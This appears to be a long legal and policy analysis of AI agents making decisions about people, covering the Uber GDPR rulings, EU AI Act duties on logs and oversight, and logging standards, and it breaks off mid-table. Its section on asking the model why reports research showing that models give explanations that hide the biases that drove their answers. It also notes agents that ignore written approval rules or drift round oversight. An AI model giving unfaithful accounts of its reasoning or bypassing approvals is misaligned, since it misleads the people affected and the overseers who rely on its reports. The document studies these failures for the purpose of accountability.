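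Metikoš reports that the appeal court also ruled that drivers were entitled to know the factors Uber considered and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail to understand the reasons for the decisions. Uber argued that this would expose its anti-fraud methods, but the court found that a complete refusal to explain was neither necessary nor proportionate.

Metikoš is less happy with another part of the ruling, which limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. An Austrian regulator had granted a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. Under the Dutch reading, an organisation that adds a meaningful human review no longer owes this explanation, even if the software shaped the result. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills the gap with a separate right to an explanation for some high-risk systems.

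Uber was slow to comply. In October 2023 a Dutch court refused to cap penalties of €4,000 a day, which had reached €584,000, as TechCrunch reported in *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023). Two drivers had received no information about the automated flags that triggered their reviews.

A third driver had received an explanation that the judge found clear and, for the time being, sufficient. Uber had told him that a rule compared the rides he completed with the cancelled rides for which he collected a fee. He had a disproportionate number of paid cancellations in a short period, so the rule flagged possible fraud. The driver wanted to know the exact ratio that triggered the flag, but the judge let Uber withhold it because drivers could otherwise cheat while staying just below it.

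### The price of leaving people out

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over similar practices. The French authority, CNIL, had passed on a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) gives the grounds for the fine. Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud and temporarily or permanently deactivated others for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention in these decisions. It had fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers.

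Uber plans to appeal. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The investigation covered 2018 to 2022, but that figure covers only 2021 and excludes everyone suspended for suspected fraud.

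Companies often let an AI agent take a reversible step at once, such as temporarily suspending an account, and leave the final decision to a person. In the regulator's view, that first step can itself be an automated decision if the account holder loses their income in the meantime.

Small decisions can also matter collectively. In one of the 2023 cases, the appeal court treated Uber's automated pricing as a series of successive decisions, each with financial consequences, that together affected drivers considerably. A collective action, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, now alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 by automatically setting pay and allocating rides. If the claim succeeds, a company may have to justify thousands of minor choices made by an agent, even if the company had never thought of those choices as decisions.

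### Two letters to a rejected applicant

Suppose the rejected applicant asks the employer for an explanation under Article 15. Many companies might be tempted to send something like this:

> Thank you for applying. We use an advanced AI system to compare each applicant's skills, experience and other relevant factors with the needs of the role. On this occasion, other candidates were a closer match. We can't share further details because the system is confidential.

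This letter would almost certainly fail the test. The applicant can't tell which of their data affected the decision, what counted against them or whether a person was involved. The employer has also decided for itself that the method is secret, when a regulator or court should weigh that claim. Attaching the agent's complete log wouldn't help, because a description of every step also fails the test.

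The following letter could pass:

> Software rejected your application for warehouse manager on 3 November without anyone at the company reading it. Our system sent the work history and certificates from your CV, but not your name, age or address, to a rating service run by another company. Experience of managing a warehouse counts most in the rating, followed by safety certificates. You scored 41 out of 100, and we reject applications below 60. The main reason was that we ask for three years of experience and the system recorded fourteen months, from March 2021 to May 2022. We have since repeated the rating 20 times, changing only your experience to three years, and every score was above 60. If the dates are wrong, or you disagree for any other reason, you can reply to this email, and a recruiter who can reverse the decision will read your full application and whatever you add.

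An applicant who still works in that warehouse will see that the software misread the end date. The letter might comply with the GDPR even if it gave less detail. The Uber driver never learned the exact ratio, although it is harder to defend keeping a pass mark in hiring secret as a way to prevent fraud.

The letter doesn't make the decision lawful, because the employer still needs an exception under Article 22. The letter also satisfies the Dun & Bradstreet test only if what it says is true. The employer needs the second supplier's help to know what counts most in the rating, and if the rating comes from a language model, the supplier may not know either.

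### Asking the model why

An employer could ask an AI agent why it rejected a job applicant, and the agent would produce a concise and intelligible answer within seconds. That would meet only half the test, because the answer must also describe the procedure actually applied. Researchers can check this by changing something in the input, seeing whether the model's answer changes, and then seeing whether its explanation mentions the change.

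In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations disclose what influenced their answers. In one version, they gave two early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions and defended wrong answers with arguments about the subject matter. Such biases cut accuracy by up to 36%. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for biased answers and found only one that mentioned the bias.

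Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the same idea to models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint switched the model to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Companies have long since replaced both models, so the percentages are no guide to a current agent, but an employer could still use the method to test its own system.

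A 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks was closer to the recruiting agent. Language models decided whom to interview from CVs that differed only in signals of race and sex, such as names. When the instructions included realistic details about the company and told the model to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. A rejected man who asked such a system for its reasons might have received an explanation that mentioned his experience but not his name.

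People also give inaccurate explanations of their own decisions. A recruiter may sincerely blame an applicant's experience when the real reason was an accent, and employers send out such explanations every day. This is a good reason not to treat human review as a cure, but it does little to justify relying on the model's own account, because an organisation can test that account. It can run the same CV through the model twenty times with different names and see whether the result changes. The same test wouldn't work on a recruiter, who would remember the earlier readings.

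The model's account is still somewhat useful as a lead. If the agent's notes mention fourteen months of experience, the employer knows where to look in the CV. But the employer should confirm the reason by other means before putting it in a letter.

### Building the explanation from evidence

The organisation should start with the log, which should contain the facts the agent extracted from the CV, the request it sent to the scoring agent, the rating it received and the instruction that turned the rating into a rejection. The organisation could find the misread date by comparing the extracted facts with the CV, without knowing how the model works.

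To find out how much the applicant's length of experience affected the rating, the employer needs a counterfactual test. It reruns the rating with the original facts, then with only the length of experience changed, using the same model version and instructions. It has to do this repeatedly because agents can act differently each time. If the original application fails in 19 of 20 runs and the altered one in 1 of 20, experience clearly made a difference. If they fail in 11 and 9 of the 20 runs, the employer has no good evidence for its stated reason, and its system treats this applicant more or less at random.

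These tests have limits:

- They cover only the factors that somebody thinks of changing. An employer that never varies the name will not discover that it matters.
- Two sufficient reasons can hide each other. An applicant who lacks both the experience and a compulsory certificate will still fail when either one is corrected, so the employer has to change them together as well.
- The supplier may have withdrawn the model version that made the decision. A test on its successor is weaker evidence.

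An employer can avoid much of this work by giving the language model a smaller role. The model could extract dates and certificates from the CV, and a fixed rule could then decide who goes through. Uber was able to give one driver an adequate explanation in a few sentences largely because a rule with only a few inputs had flagged him. But fixed rules are crude, and they turn away unusual candidates whom a language model might have identified as promising, which is one reason employers want to use the model.

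### Changes to Article 22 in the EU and Britain

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. It would also allow an organisation to rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision, which would help the employer with forty applications. The wording that the CJEU interpreted in both credit cases remains the law until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt a change.

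The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK version of the GDPR, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. The general prohibition on significant automated decisions now applies only to those that use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. An organisation can take other significant decisions automatically on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using data. It must still inform people about these decisions, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention when they ask for it.

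The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so whether human involvement is meaningful, the question Uber lost on in Amsterdam, still matters in Britain. A British employer no longer has to show that automated screening is necessary, but it must handle an applicant's challenge properly. In deciding how much an employer must explain, British courts may take account of the Dun & Bradstreet ruling but don't have to follow it.

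## The EU AI Act: logs, instructions, oversight and the split between provider and deployer

The EU's AI Act requires the company that built a recruiting agent to give it a log and a stop button. The GDPR doesn't require either, though it limits what an employer may do with an applicant's data. The Act is largely a product safety law and shares its framework with EU rules on toys and medical devices. Most of its duties fall on providers, who must meet them before they put a system on the market. Deployers have fewer duties, which concern how they use the system.

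In July 2026 the EU amended the 2024 Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not change the substance of the rules on logs, instructions and oversight. The main change to these rules is their starting date, which is now 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. An employer with a recruiting agent therefore has about another year to prepare.

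### How an agent becomes high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents, so whether an agent is a high-risk AI system depends on its use. The high-risk category covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices. It also covers uses listed in an annex, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. Nannini and colleagues point out that the same model with the same tools can therefore fall under very different rules. Its provider faces the full set of high-risk requirements if it screens CVs, while only the transparency rules apply if it summarises meeting notes.

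Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes them. This would make it difficult for the provider of a general office agent to stay out of the high-risk category by never mentioning hiring. Banning recruitment in the terms of service wouldn't help either if the advertisements showed the agent sorting CVs.

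Article 6(3) exempts an agent that works on a listed task from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for somebody else's assessment. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasons and register the system. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means evaluating them automatically from their personal data, as a recruiting agent does when it rates applicants.

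A provider could also try splitting the work between agents, so that one extracts dates from the CV, another compares them with the job description and a third writes the email. Each agent might look harmless alone. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines cover agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, reports that the draft treats analysing and filtering applications as a single high-risk process where this may restrict access to jobs. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the CJEU can settle what the Act means.

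The Act is harder to apply when an agent begins a listed use on its own. Suppose a manager tells a general office agent to arrange Christmas cover at the warehouse, and it ranks the staff by their attendance records before assigning shifts. Allocating work on the basis of individual behaviour is a listed use, but neither the manager nor the supplier chose it. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, finds the Act poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, because its rules depend on somebody having chosen that purpose.

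### Who owes which duty

The table shows the main duties for a recruiting agent.

| Duty | Owed by | Owed to | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Provider | No named recipient; the provider, deployer and regulators use the logs | 2 December 2027 |
| Supply instructions for use (13) | Provider | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Design the system so that people can oversee it (14) | Provider | Deployer and its overseers | 2 December 2027 |
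| Keep logs for at least six months (19 and 26(6)) | Provider and deployer, each for logs under its control | Regulators who ask for evidence | 2 December 2027 |
| Assign competent overseers (26(2)) | Deployer | No named recipient; it protects the people affected | 2 December 2027 |
| Announce the system at the workplace (26(7)) | Deployer, as employer | Affected workers and their representatives | 2 December 2027 |
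| Tell people that a high-risk system helps decide about them (26(11)) | Deployer | Those people, such as applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Reveal that a person is dealing with AI (50(1)) | Provider | Anyone interacting directly with the system | 2 August 2026 |
| Explain a decision (86) | Deployer | The affected person, on request | With the high-risk rules |

For every duty in the table except the last, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Smaller companies face lower limits. The Act's list of fines does not cover Article 86, so penalties for refusing an explanation fall under the general rule in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99 Penalties*, which requires each member state to set its own. The penalty for a refusal could be much higher in one country than in another.

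None of this money goes to the applicant. Under Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but this does not guarantee a decision on the applicant's own case. An applicant who wants compensation still needs a claim under other law, such as anti-discrimination law.

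### Logs for whom?

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or undergo a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in operation.

The purposes of logging listed in Article 12 don't include explaining a decision to a rejected applicant. A log might record the time, software version and errors of every run, which would be useful to an engineer, but omit the employment dates that the agent took from the CV. It is unclear whether such a log would comply. The Act requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", and a regulator could reasonably insist on more when the system is used to reject people. But the article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric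 identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. Providers of recruitment systems will have to look to technical standards that are still in draft. Until those are finished, the duty under the GDPR to explain the procedure actually applied is a better reason to record what the agent extracted.

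Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, but a provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Years later, a regulator may therefore have a description of how the agent was meant to work but no record of how it handled a particular applicant.

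Six months is short for hiring disputes. CK's case against the Austrian credit agency took more than five years, and Mobley's case against Workday is in its fourth year. An employer would be sensible to keep its logs at least until the time limit for a discrimination claim has passed. But the logs are full of personal data, and under data protection law the employer shouldn't keep that data without a reason. A fixed retention period with a written justification is probably the best way to meet both needs.

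Each company also only has to keep logs "under their control", so if the recruiting agent runs on its supplier's servers, the employer may have nothing to keep. The scoring agent in the example is high-risk too, so its supplier has its own duty to keep logs. The developer of the general-purpose model inside either agent doesn't have that duty. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with suppliers of models, tools and components on the information and technical access it needs. The employer is not a party to that agreement, and should find out before buying the agent whether it covers the model's outputs.

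### Instructions and oversight

The instructions for use must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that could make it risky, the arrangements for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. The provider must describe the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output only "where applicable", and its performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate". A provider whose language model can't explain its ratings of job applicants might conclude that it has nothing to describe, and the employer would then not learn of the problem until an applicant asked for an explanation.

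The deployer is legally required to use the system according to these instructions. If they require a recruiter to read every rejection, an employer that skips this step breaks the law even if the agent works perfectly. This tempts providers to write demanding instructions and blame deployers for not following them. Article 14 limits this somewhat by requiring that any oversight measure the provider leaves to the deployer be appropriate for the deployer to carry out.

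The provider and the deployer share responsibility for oversight. The provider must build a system that people can monitor, interpret, overrule and stop. The deployer must assign people with the competence, training and authority to do this, and support them. A junior recruiter who needs a director's permission to stop the system would not have enough authority.

The Act requires two people to separately confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions for police and border work. For other systems, it doesn't require a person to approve every decision, but oversight must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Nannini and colleagues read this to mean that someone must be able to intervene before an agent takes an irreversible action that would leave an unacceptable risk, rather than only review its work afterwards. It is less obvious whether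 this applies to a rejection email, which an employer can retract with an apology, than to a payment or a deleted database.

They also argue, more practically, that a written instruction to the model is a poor safeguard because the model may not follow it. An agent told never to send a rejection without approval might still do so. It is safer to build the email tool so that it cannot send anything without a recruiter's approval. Similarly, an agent that only summarises emails should not be able to send or delete them. The Act doesn't go into such detail, but a provider that relied on a prompt would have trouble showing that people could oversee the agent effectively.

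Waiting for approval can halt an agent's work, which gives the deployer a reason to switch the approvals off. Nannini and colleagues propose suspending only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. While a recruiter considers one rejection, the agent can continue to arrange interviews for other applicants. This would remove one excuse for weak oversight, but the recruiter may still get bored and stop paying attention. The Act does little about this problem. Providers must enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a machine, but awareness alone seems unlikely to keep someone alert through several hundred applications.

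Some deployers must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer doesn't have to, even though being refused a job can matter as much as being refused a loan.

### What workers and applicants can find out

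An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. It must also tell job applicants if it uses such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. This second duty is broader than the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions because it also covers systems that "assist in making" decisions. An employer whose recruiters carefully review every rating will therefore have to notify applicants under the AI Act, even though that GDPR rule does not require it.

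Article 50 already applies, whatever the level of risk. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission lists AI agents, along with chatbots and avatars, as systems this covers. An agent that conducts a first interview by chat is clearly covered, but it is less clear whether sending a single rejection email counts as direct interaction.

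An applicant learns little about the decision from even a perfect notice under Article 50, because an agent may have written the rejection email after a person made the decision, or the reverse. Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate content to mark that content in a way that software can detect. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add these marks.

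The right to an explanation in Article 86 is more useful. It applies when a deployer bases a decision about a person on the output of a listed high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Critical infrastructure systems are among the exceptions, and the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

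Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, unlike the GDPR right as the Amsterdam appeal court interpreted it. If a human reviewer really did decide to deactivate a driver because of a software flag, the driver could still use Article 86, provided that the software was a listed high-risk system. But the explanation may be less detailed than under the GDPR. An employer might answer that a rating system compared the applicant's experience with the vacancy, that a recruiter relied on the rating, and that too little experience was the main reason. This describes the system's role and the main element of the decision, but not how the system arrived at its rating. The courts will have to decide whether that is enough.

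The applicant can demand this explanation only from the deployer. SCHUFA was itself responsible for its score under the GDPR, but Article 86 gives the applicant no similar claim against the supplier of the scoring agent. The employer has to explain a product it didn't build, using whatever information the instructions and its contract provide.

### When the employer becomes the provider

Employers rarely leave the software they buy unchanged. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on all the duties of a provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk (European Commission, *Article 25*, official consolidated text).

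A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the process of showing that the system meets the high-risk requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose the provider assessed. Whoever makes such a change needs a new conformity assessment. For recruitment systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself, but it needs technical documentation, a quality management system and a good understanding of how the product works.

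Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department then uses the system to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. If the original assessment didn't cover these changes, they are likely to amount to a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

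Most changes will be smaller and harder to classify. The employer in the recruitment example might do any of the following with its agent.

| Change | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Raises the pass mark from 60 to 70 on the supplier's settings page | Probably still a deployer if the supplier's assessment allowed for this range |
| Uses an agent assessed for warehouse jobs to screen accountants | Unclear, because the use is still recruitment but the applicants and criteria are different |
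| Lets the agent search applicants' social media | Probably a provider, since the new tool and data bring new risks |
| Removes the recruiter's approval before rejections go out | May become a provider if this undermines the assessed oversight; breaks the instructions if they require approval |
| Presents the agent to applicants under the company's own brand | A provider on a literal reading, though a contract can allocate the duties differently |

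The supplier can influence several of these answers in advance. If its assessment covers many kinds of job and a wide range of settings, customers can make more changes without becoming providers. A narrow assessment saves the supplier some work but leaves its customers with more of the risk. Schnurr describes this as a strategic choice for providers. The instructions for use must list any changes the provider planned for, so an employer can check them before signing the contract.

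Once a customer becomes the provider, the supplier stops being the provider of that system but must cooperate with the customer. Under the July amendments, this includes providing adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A supplier doesn't have to do any of this if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. That exception suits the maker of a general office assistant, but it shouldn't help the maker of a recruiting agent, because such an agent is high-risk from the start.

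The supplier may never learn that a customer has modified its agent. Schnurr finds no direct duty on customers to tell the original provider about a modification, and a supplier with thousands of customers can't easily monitor them all. The customer may think it has only adjusted some settings, while the supplier assumes the product is still the one it assessed, so a regulator investigating a complaint could be the first to discover that nobody has assessed the modified agent.

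A company that builds its own CV filter on top of a general-purpose AI system becomes a provider because it has given that system a high-risk purpose. Schnurr considers it unclear whether the same applies when recruiters paste CVs into the office chatbot and ask for a comparison, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. (His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though he wrote it in a personal capacity.) The warning is reasonable, but a recruiter who interviews only the top five people in the chatbot's comparison is using it for screening. Under a high threshold, the applicants would have none of the protections that come with a recruiting agent.

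### Why the high-risk rules are late

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The rules were delayed because companies lacked the technical standards and official guidance they needed to comply. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but consultation on a draft began only on 19 May. According to a presentation published by the Council of the EU, the Commission had first proposed that the rules start once it confirmed that enough support was available, or on set final dates if it never did. The Parliament and the member states' governments preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the rules will now start even if the standards are late again.

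Digital rights groups objected that the delay would leave people without protection while the technology spread. The objection has some force in recruitment, because employers already use these systems. Employers also don't need technical standards to carry out some of the postponed duties, such as keeping their existing logs for six months, training an overseer or telling applicants about the software. The EU could have delayed the conformity assessments and let these simpler duties start on time. Instead, applicants must rely on the GDPR, discrimination law and the notice under Article 50 until December 2027.

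The Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026, when the rules for listed uses were due to begin. If the cut-off moves with the new starting date, more systems will be exempt. The exemption may matter less for agents than for older software, because suppliers often replace an agent's underlying model, and a big enough replacement could count as a significant change.

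### Agents that change by themselves

An agent's behaviour can also change without anyone reconfiguring it. Suppose the recruiting agent keeps notes on what recruiters do with its shortlists. After six months, the notes show that recruiters seldom interview people with long commutes, and the agent begins to score those candidates lower. The model, instructions and settings have not changed, but the agent no longer behaves as it did when its provider tested it.

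In April 2026 Nannini and colleagues argued that high-risk agents with untraceable drift of this kind can't be lawfully placed on the EU market. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. The conformity assessment covers the behaviour that the provider foresaw and tested.
2. An unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose is a substantial modification, and the system then needs a new assessment.
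3. Some variation is part of the assessed design, such as choosing between documented tools. But an agent may also combine tools in unexpected ways, build up memory that shifts its behaviour, or develop ways round human oversight.
4. If the provider can't distinguish such drift from the ordinary variation between runs, it doesn't know whether the agent is still the system it assessed.
5. The provider therefore can't demonstrate compliance with the requirements on logging, oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring.

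Their timing is wrong. They call this the current legal position because the requirements are "already binding", although elsewhere they limit that claim to systems released after the applicable dates. In April even the original starting date was four months away, so they are predicting the legal position in December 2027.

The second step is also questionable, because a substantial modification has to be a change to the system. The notes about commutes are arguably part of the system, so their growth could qualify. But an agent that uses its original tools in a surprising way has not obviously changed, and its provider may have tested it too narrowly. In that case, the provider would still have to answer for an inadequate risk assessment.

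The Act also allows more variable behaviour than the argument implies. Providers must test against "probabilistic thresholds" and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, which need not be zero. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications under Article 43(4). A provider could specify, for example, how far the agent's memory may shift its ratings. Schnurr adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

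But a limit is useful only if the provider can tell when the agent has crossed it. The Act supports Nannini and colleagues on this point, since one purpose of logging under Article 12 is to identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. They recommend that providers save regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, and set an automatic alert for differences above a threshold. Providers should then follow a documented procedure to decide whether the difference is a substantial modification.

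Such comparisons can detect large changes but easily miss small ones. Suppose the agent wrongly rejected 20 of 400 fictional applicants in its original assessment, an error rate of 5%. If errors are independent and the true rate stays at 5%, a repeat of the test will usually produce between 11 and 29 errors by chance. Forty errors would be strong evidence of drift. But if the true rate rose to 6%, the test would produce about 24 errors on average, well within that range. The provider would need about 1,900 fictional applicants to have a roughly 50% chance of detecting that rise by the same standard. It would also have to test a copy of the agent with its accumulated memory, because a fresh copy wouldn't have the notes about commutes.

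Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath which found that drift in multi-agent systems is measurable but doesn't progress at a steady rate, so one reassuring test is weak evidence of how a system will behave the following month.

The argument therefore holds for untraceable drift, but how many agents it rules out depends on their design. A provider can erase the recruiting agent's memory after each application, fix the model version and restrict its tools. The agent's behaviour still varies from run to run, but it has little opportunity to drift. It also never learns from its users, which seems an acceptable limitation when deciding who gets a job interview.

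The European Commission's view of agents does not really answer this argument. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* considers the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models sufficient to cover agents. The news service MLex reported doubts about whether agents always count as AI systems, in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*. Nannini and colleagues agree with the Commission that the Act covers agents, but they claim that some of these agents can't meet its requirements. The Commission doesn't discuss drift in its answer, and it describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

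The Commission has since published guidelines on the transparency duties in Article 50, but these cover disclosure, not drift. As of its May draft on classification, it was still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 and planned guidance on substantial modification, which is where drift belongs. Schnurr suggests that this guidance could include a periodic check of whether many small updates, each harmless alone, together amount to a substantial modification. He is considering deliberate updates and would weigh the benefit of the check against the extra cost for companies. The same check could catch a recruiting agent that had gradually begun to mark down applicants with long commutes, if somebody had kept a snapshot of the agent from before the change began.

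## Standards for event logs, management roles and agent identity

The AI Act requires a recruiting agent to keep logs but specifies little about what they should contain. Technical standards are meant to supply the detail. Some describe how a company should organise its work with AI, and others describe what its systems should record. Standards for linking each recorded action to a particular agent and the person it acted for are at an earlier stage of development.

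### What a management-system standard covers

A management-system standard describes how an organisation should run part of its work, not how well its products should perform. The best known is ISO 9001, which covers quality. An organisation that follows such a standard sets a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses its risks, audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. Senior managers review the results, and the organisation then repeats the process.

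ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by the two main international standards bodies, applies this method to AI. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems can adopt it, including the employer and its suppliers. An organisation can leave out some of the 38 controls listed in an annex, but it must record which ones and why in a document called the statement of applicability.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in the same year. The framework is voluntary and lists outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations decide how to achieve these outcomes.

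| Subject | Controls in ISO/IEC 42001 | Closest outcomes in the NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Define and allocate responsibilities for AI (A.3.2); give people a way to report concerns (A.3.3) | Document roles and lines of communication (Govern 2.1); executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk (Govern 2.3) |
| Event logs | Decide at which stages of a system's life to keep logs, and at least keep them while it is in use (A.6.2.8) | None on logs alone; the closest is to monitor the system's behaviour in production (Measure 2.4) |
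| Information for users | Give users the information they need (A.8.2); plan how to tell them about incidents (A.8.4) | Document the system's limits and how people may use and oversee its output (Map 2.2); communicate incidents, including to affected communities (Manage 4.3) |
| Suppliers | Divide responsibilities between the organisation, its suppliers, its customers and others (A.10.2); check that suppliers' products fit its own approach to AI (A.10.3) | Have policies on risks from third parties (Govern 6.1); plan for failures in their high-risk systems (Govern 6.2) |

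The control on event logs requires very little. The accompanying guidance suggests recording when the system was used, the data it worked on, and any output outside its intended range. If the system misread an employment date and reported that a job lasted fourteen months, that output would probably not count as outside the range, because fourteen months is a normal length for a job.

Rejected applicants are not users either, so the controls on user information do little for them. ISO/IEC 42001 has a separate control that lets outsiders report harmful effects. The NIST framework goes further, as its Measure 3.3 outcome lets affected people report problems and appeal against a system's results.

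### What a certificate proves

An organisation can ask an independent certifier to check whether it meets ISO/IEC 42001. The certifier reads documents, interviews staff and examines a sample of the work. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year. The NIST framework has no such certificate, so a company that claims to follow it may never have had anyone check.

A certificate is evidence that the maker of the scoring agent has put someone in charge of AI risks, has decided what to log and audits itself. It doesn't show that the ratings are accurate or fair, or that a log exists for a particular applicant. It may not cover the scoring agent, because a company can limit certification to one office or product. The maker also chose and pays the certifier. The employer should ask for the certificate's scope and the statement of applicability, and then for a sample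 log, which would probably be more informative than the other two.

The certificate also does not show that a provider complies with the AI Act. European standards bodies wrote a different standard, EN 18286, for the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires from providers of high-risk systems. EVS's *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), an August announcement from the Estonian standards body, calls it the first harmonised European standard for the Act. Once the EU cites EN 18286 in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it would be presumed to meet only the Act's requirements for quality management, not those for logs.

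### Two standards for logs

StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes ISO/IEC 24970 as an international standard on logging for all kinds of AI systems, meant for use alongside a risk management system. EN 18229-1 is a European standard for the AI Act that covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains how ISO and its European counterpart, CEN, divide the work. Under a 1991 agreement, they avoid developing the same material twice, so ISO supplies the technical content. The European standard refers to that content, adapts it to the Act, and adds an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements. The presumption of conformity depends on that annex.

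*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German technical association VDE, summarises both drafts. Under ISO/IEC 24970, three kinds of event trigger a log entry: routine operation, automated monitoring, and human oversight, such as a recruiter overruling the agent. Entries include the time, the component involved and, where privacy permits, the user. When something fails, the log should also contain the error and its severity, any retries or fallback, whom the system notified, and how it recovered. Under EN 18229-1, providers use risk management to decide which events to log, which may be changes within the system, such as in its data or performance, or outside it, such as new users. The standard also covers what the instructions for use should say about logging.

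The information model in ISO/IEC 24970 is a sample data structure that providers can adapt, so the standard can cover anything from a medical device to an office agent. But two suppliers could both follow it and produce logs with no common identifier, so nobody could match a request in one log to the reply in the other. The detail about errors is also of limited use in hiring, because the software wouldn't detect a failure when an agent misreads a date and carries on.

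Neither standard was final in June 2026, when Smith reported on them. National bodies had voted on a draft of ISO/IEC 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). By June it had become a final draft, to which the committee can normally make only editorial changes. EN 18229-1 had just reached the enquiry stage, when national bodies first comment and vote. In August, EVS still said that standards *will* support logging. A provider preparing for December 2027 can reasonably start from the ISO draft, but the European text, which matters more legally, could still change.

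### An audit trail for the rejected applicant

The following invented trail shows what the employer would need to explain the 3 November rejection. Dale is the recruitment manager and Marsh is a recruiter. The recruiting agent is "recruit-07", and the second supplier's scoring agent is "score-22".

| No. | Time | Agent | Authorised by | Tool | Input | Model | Result | Approval |
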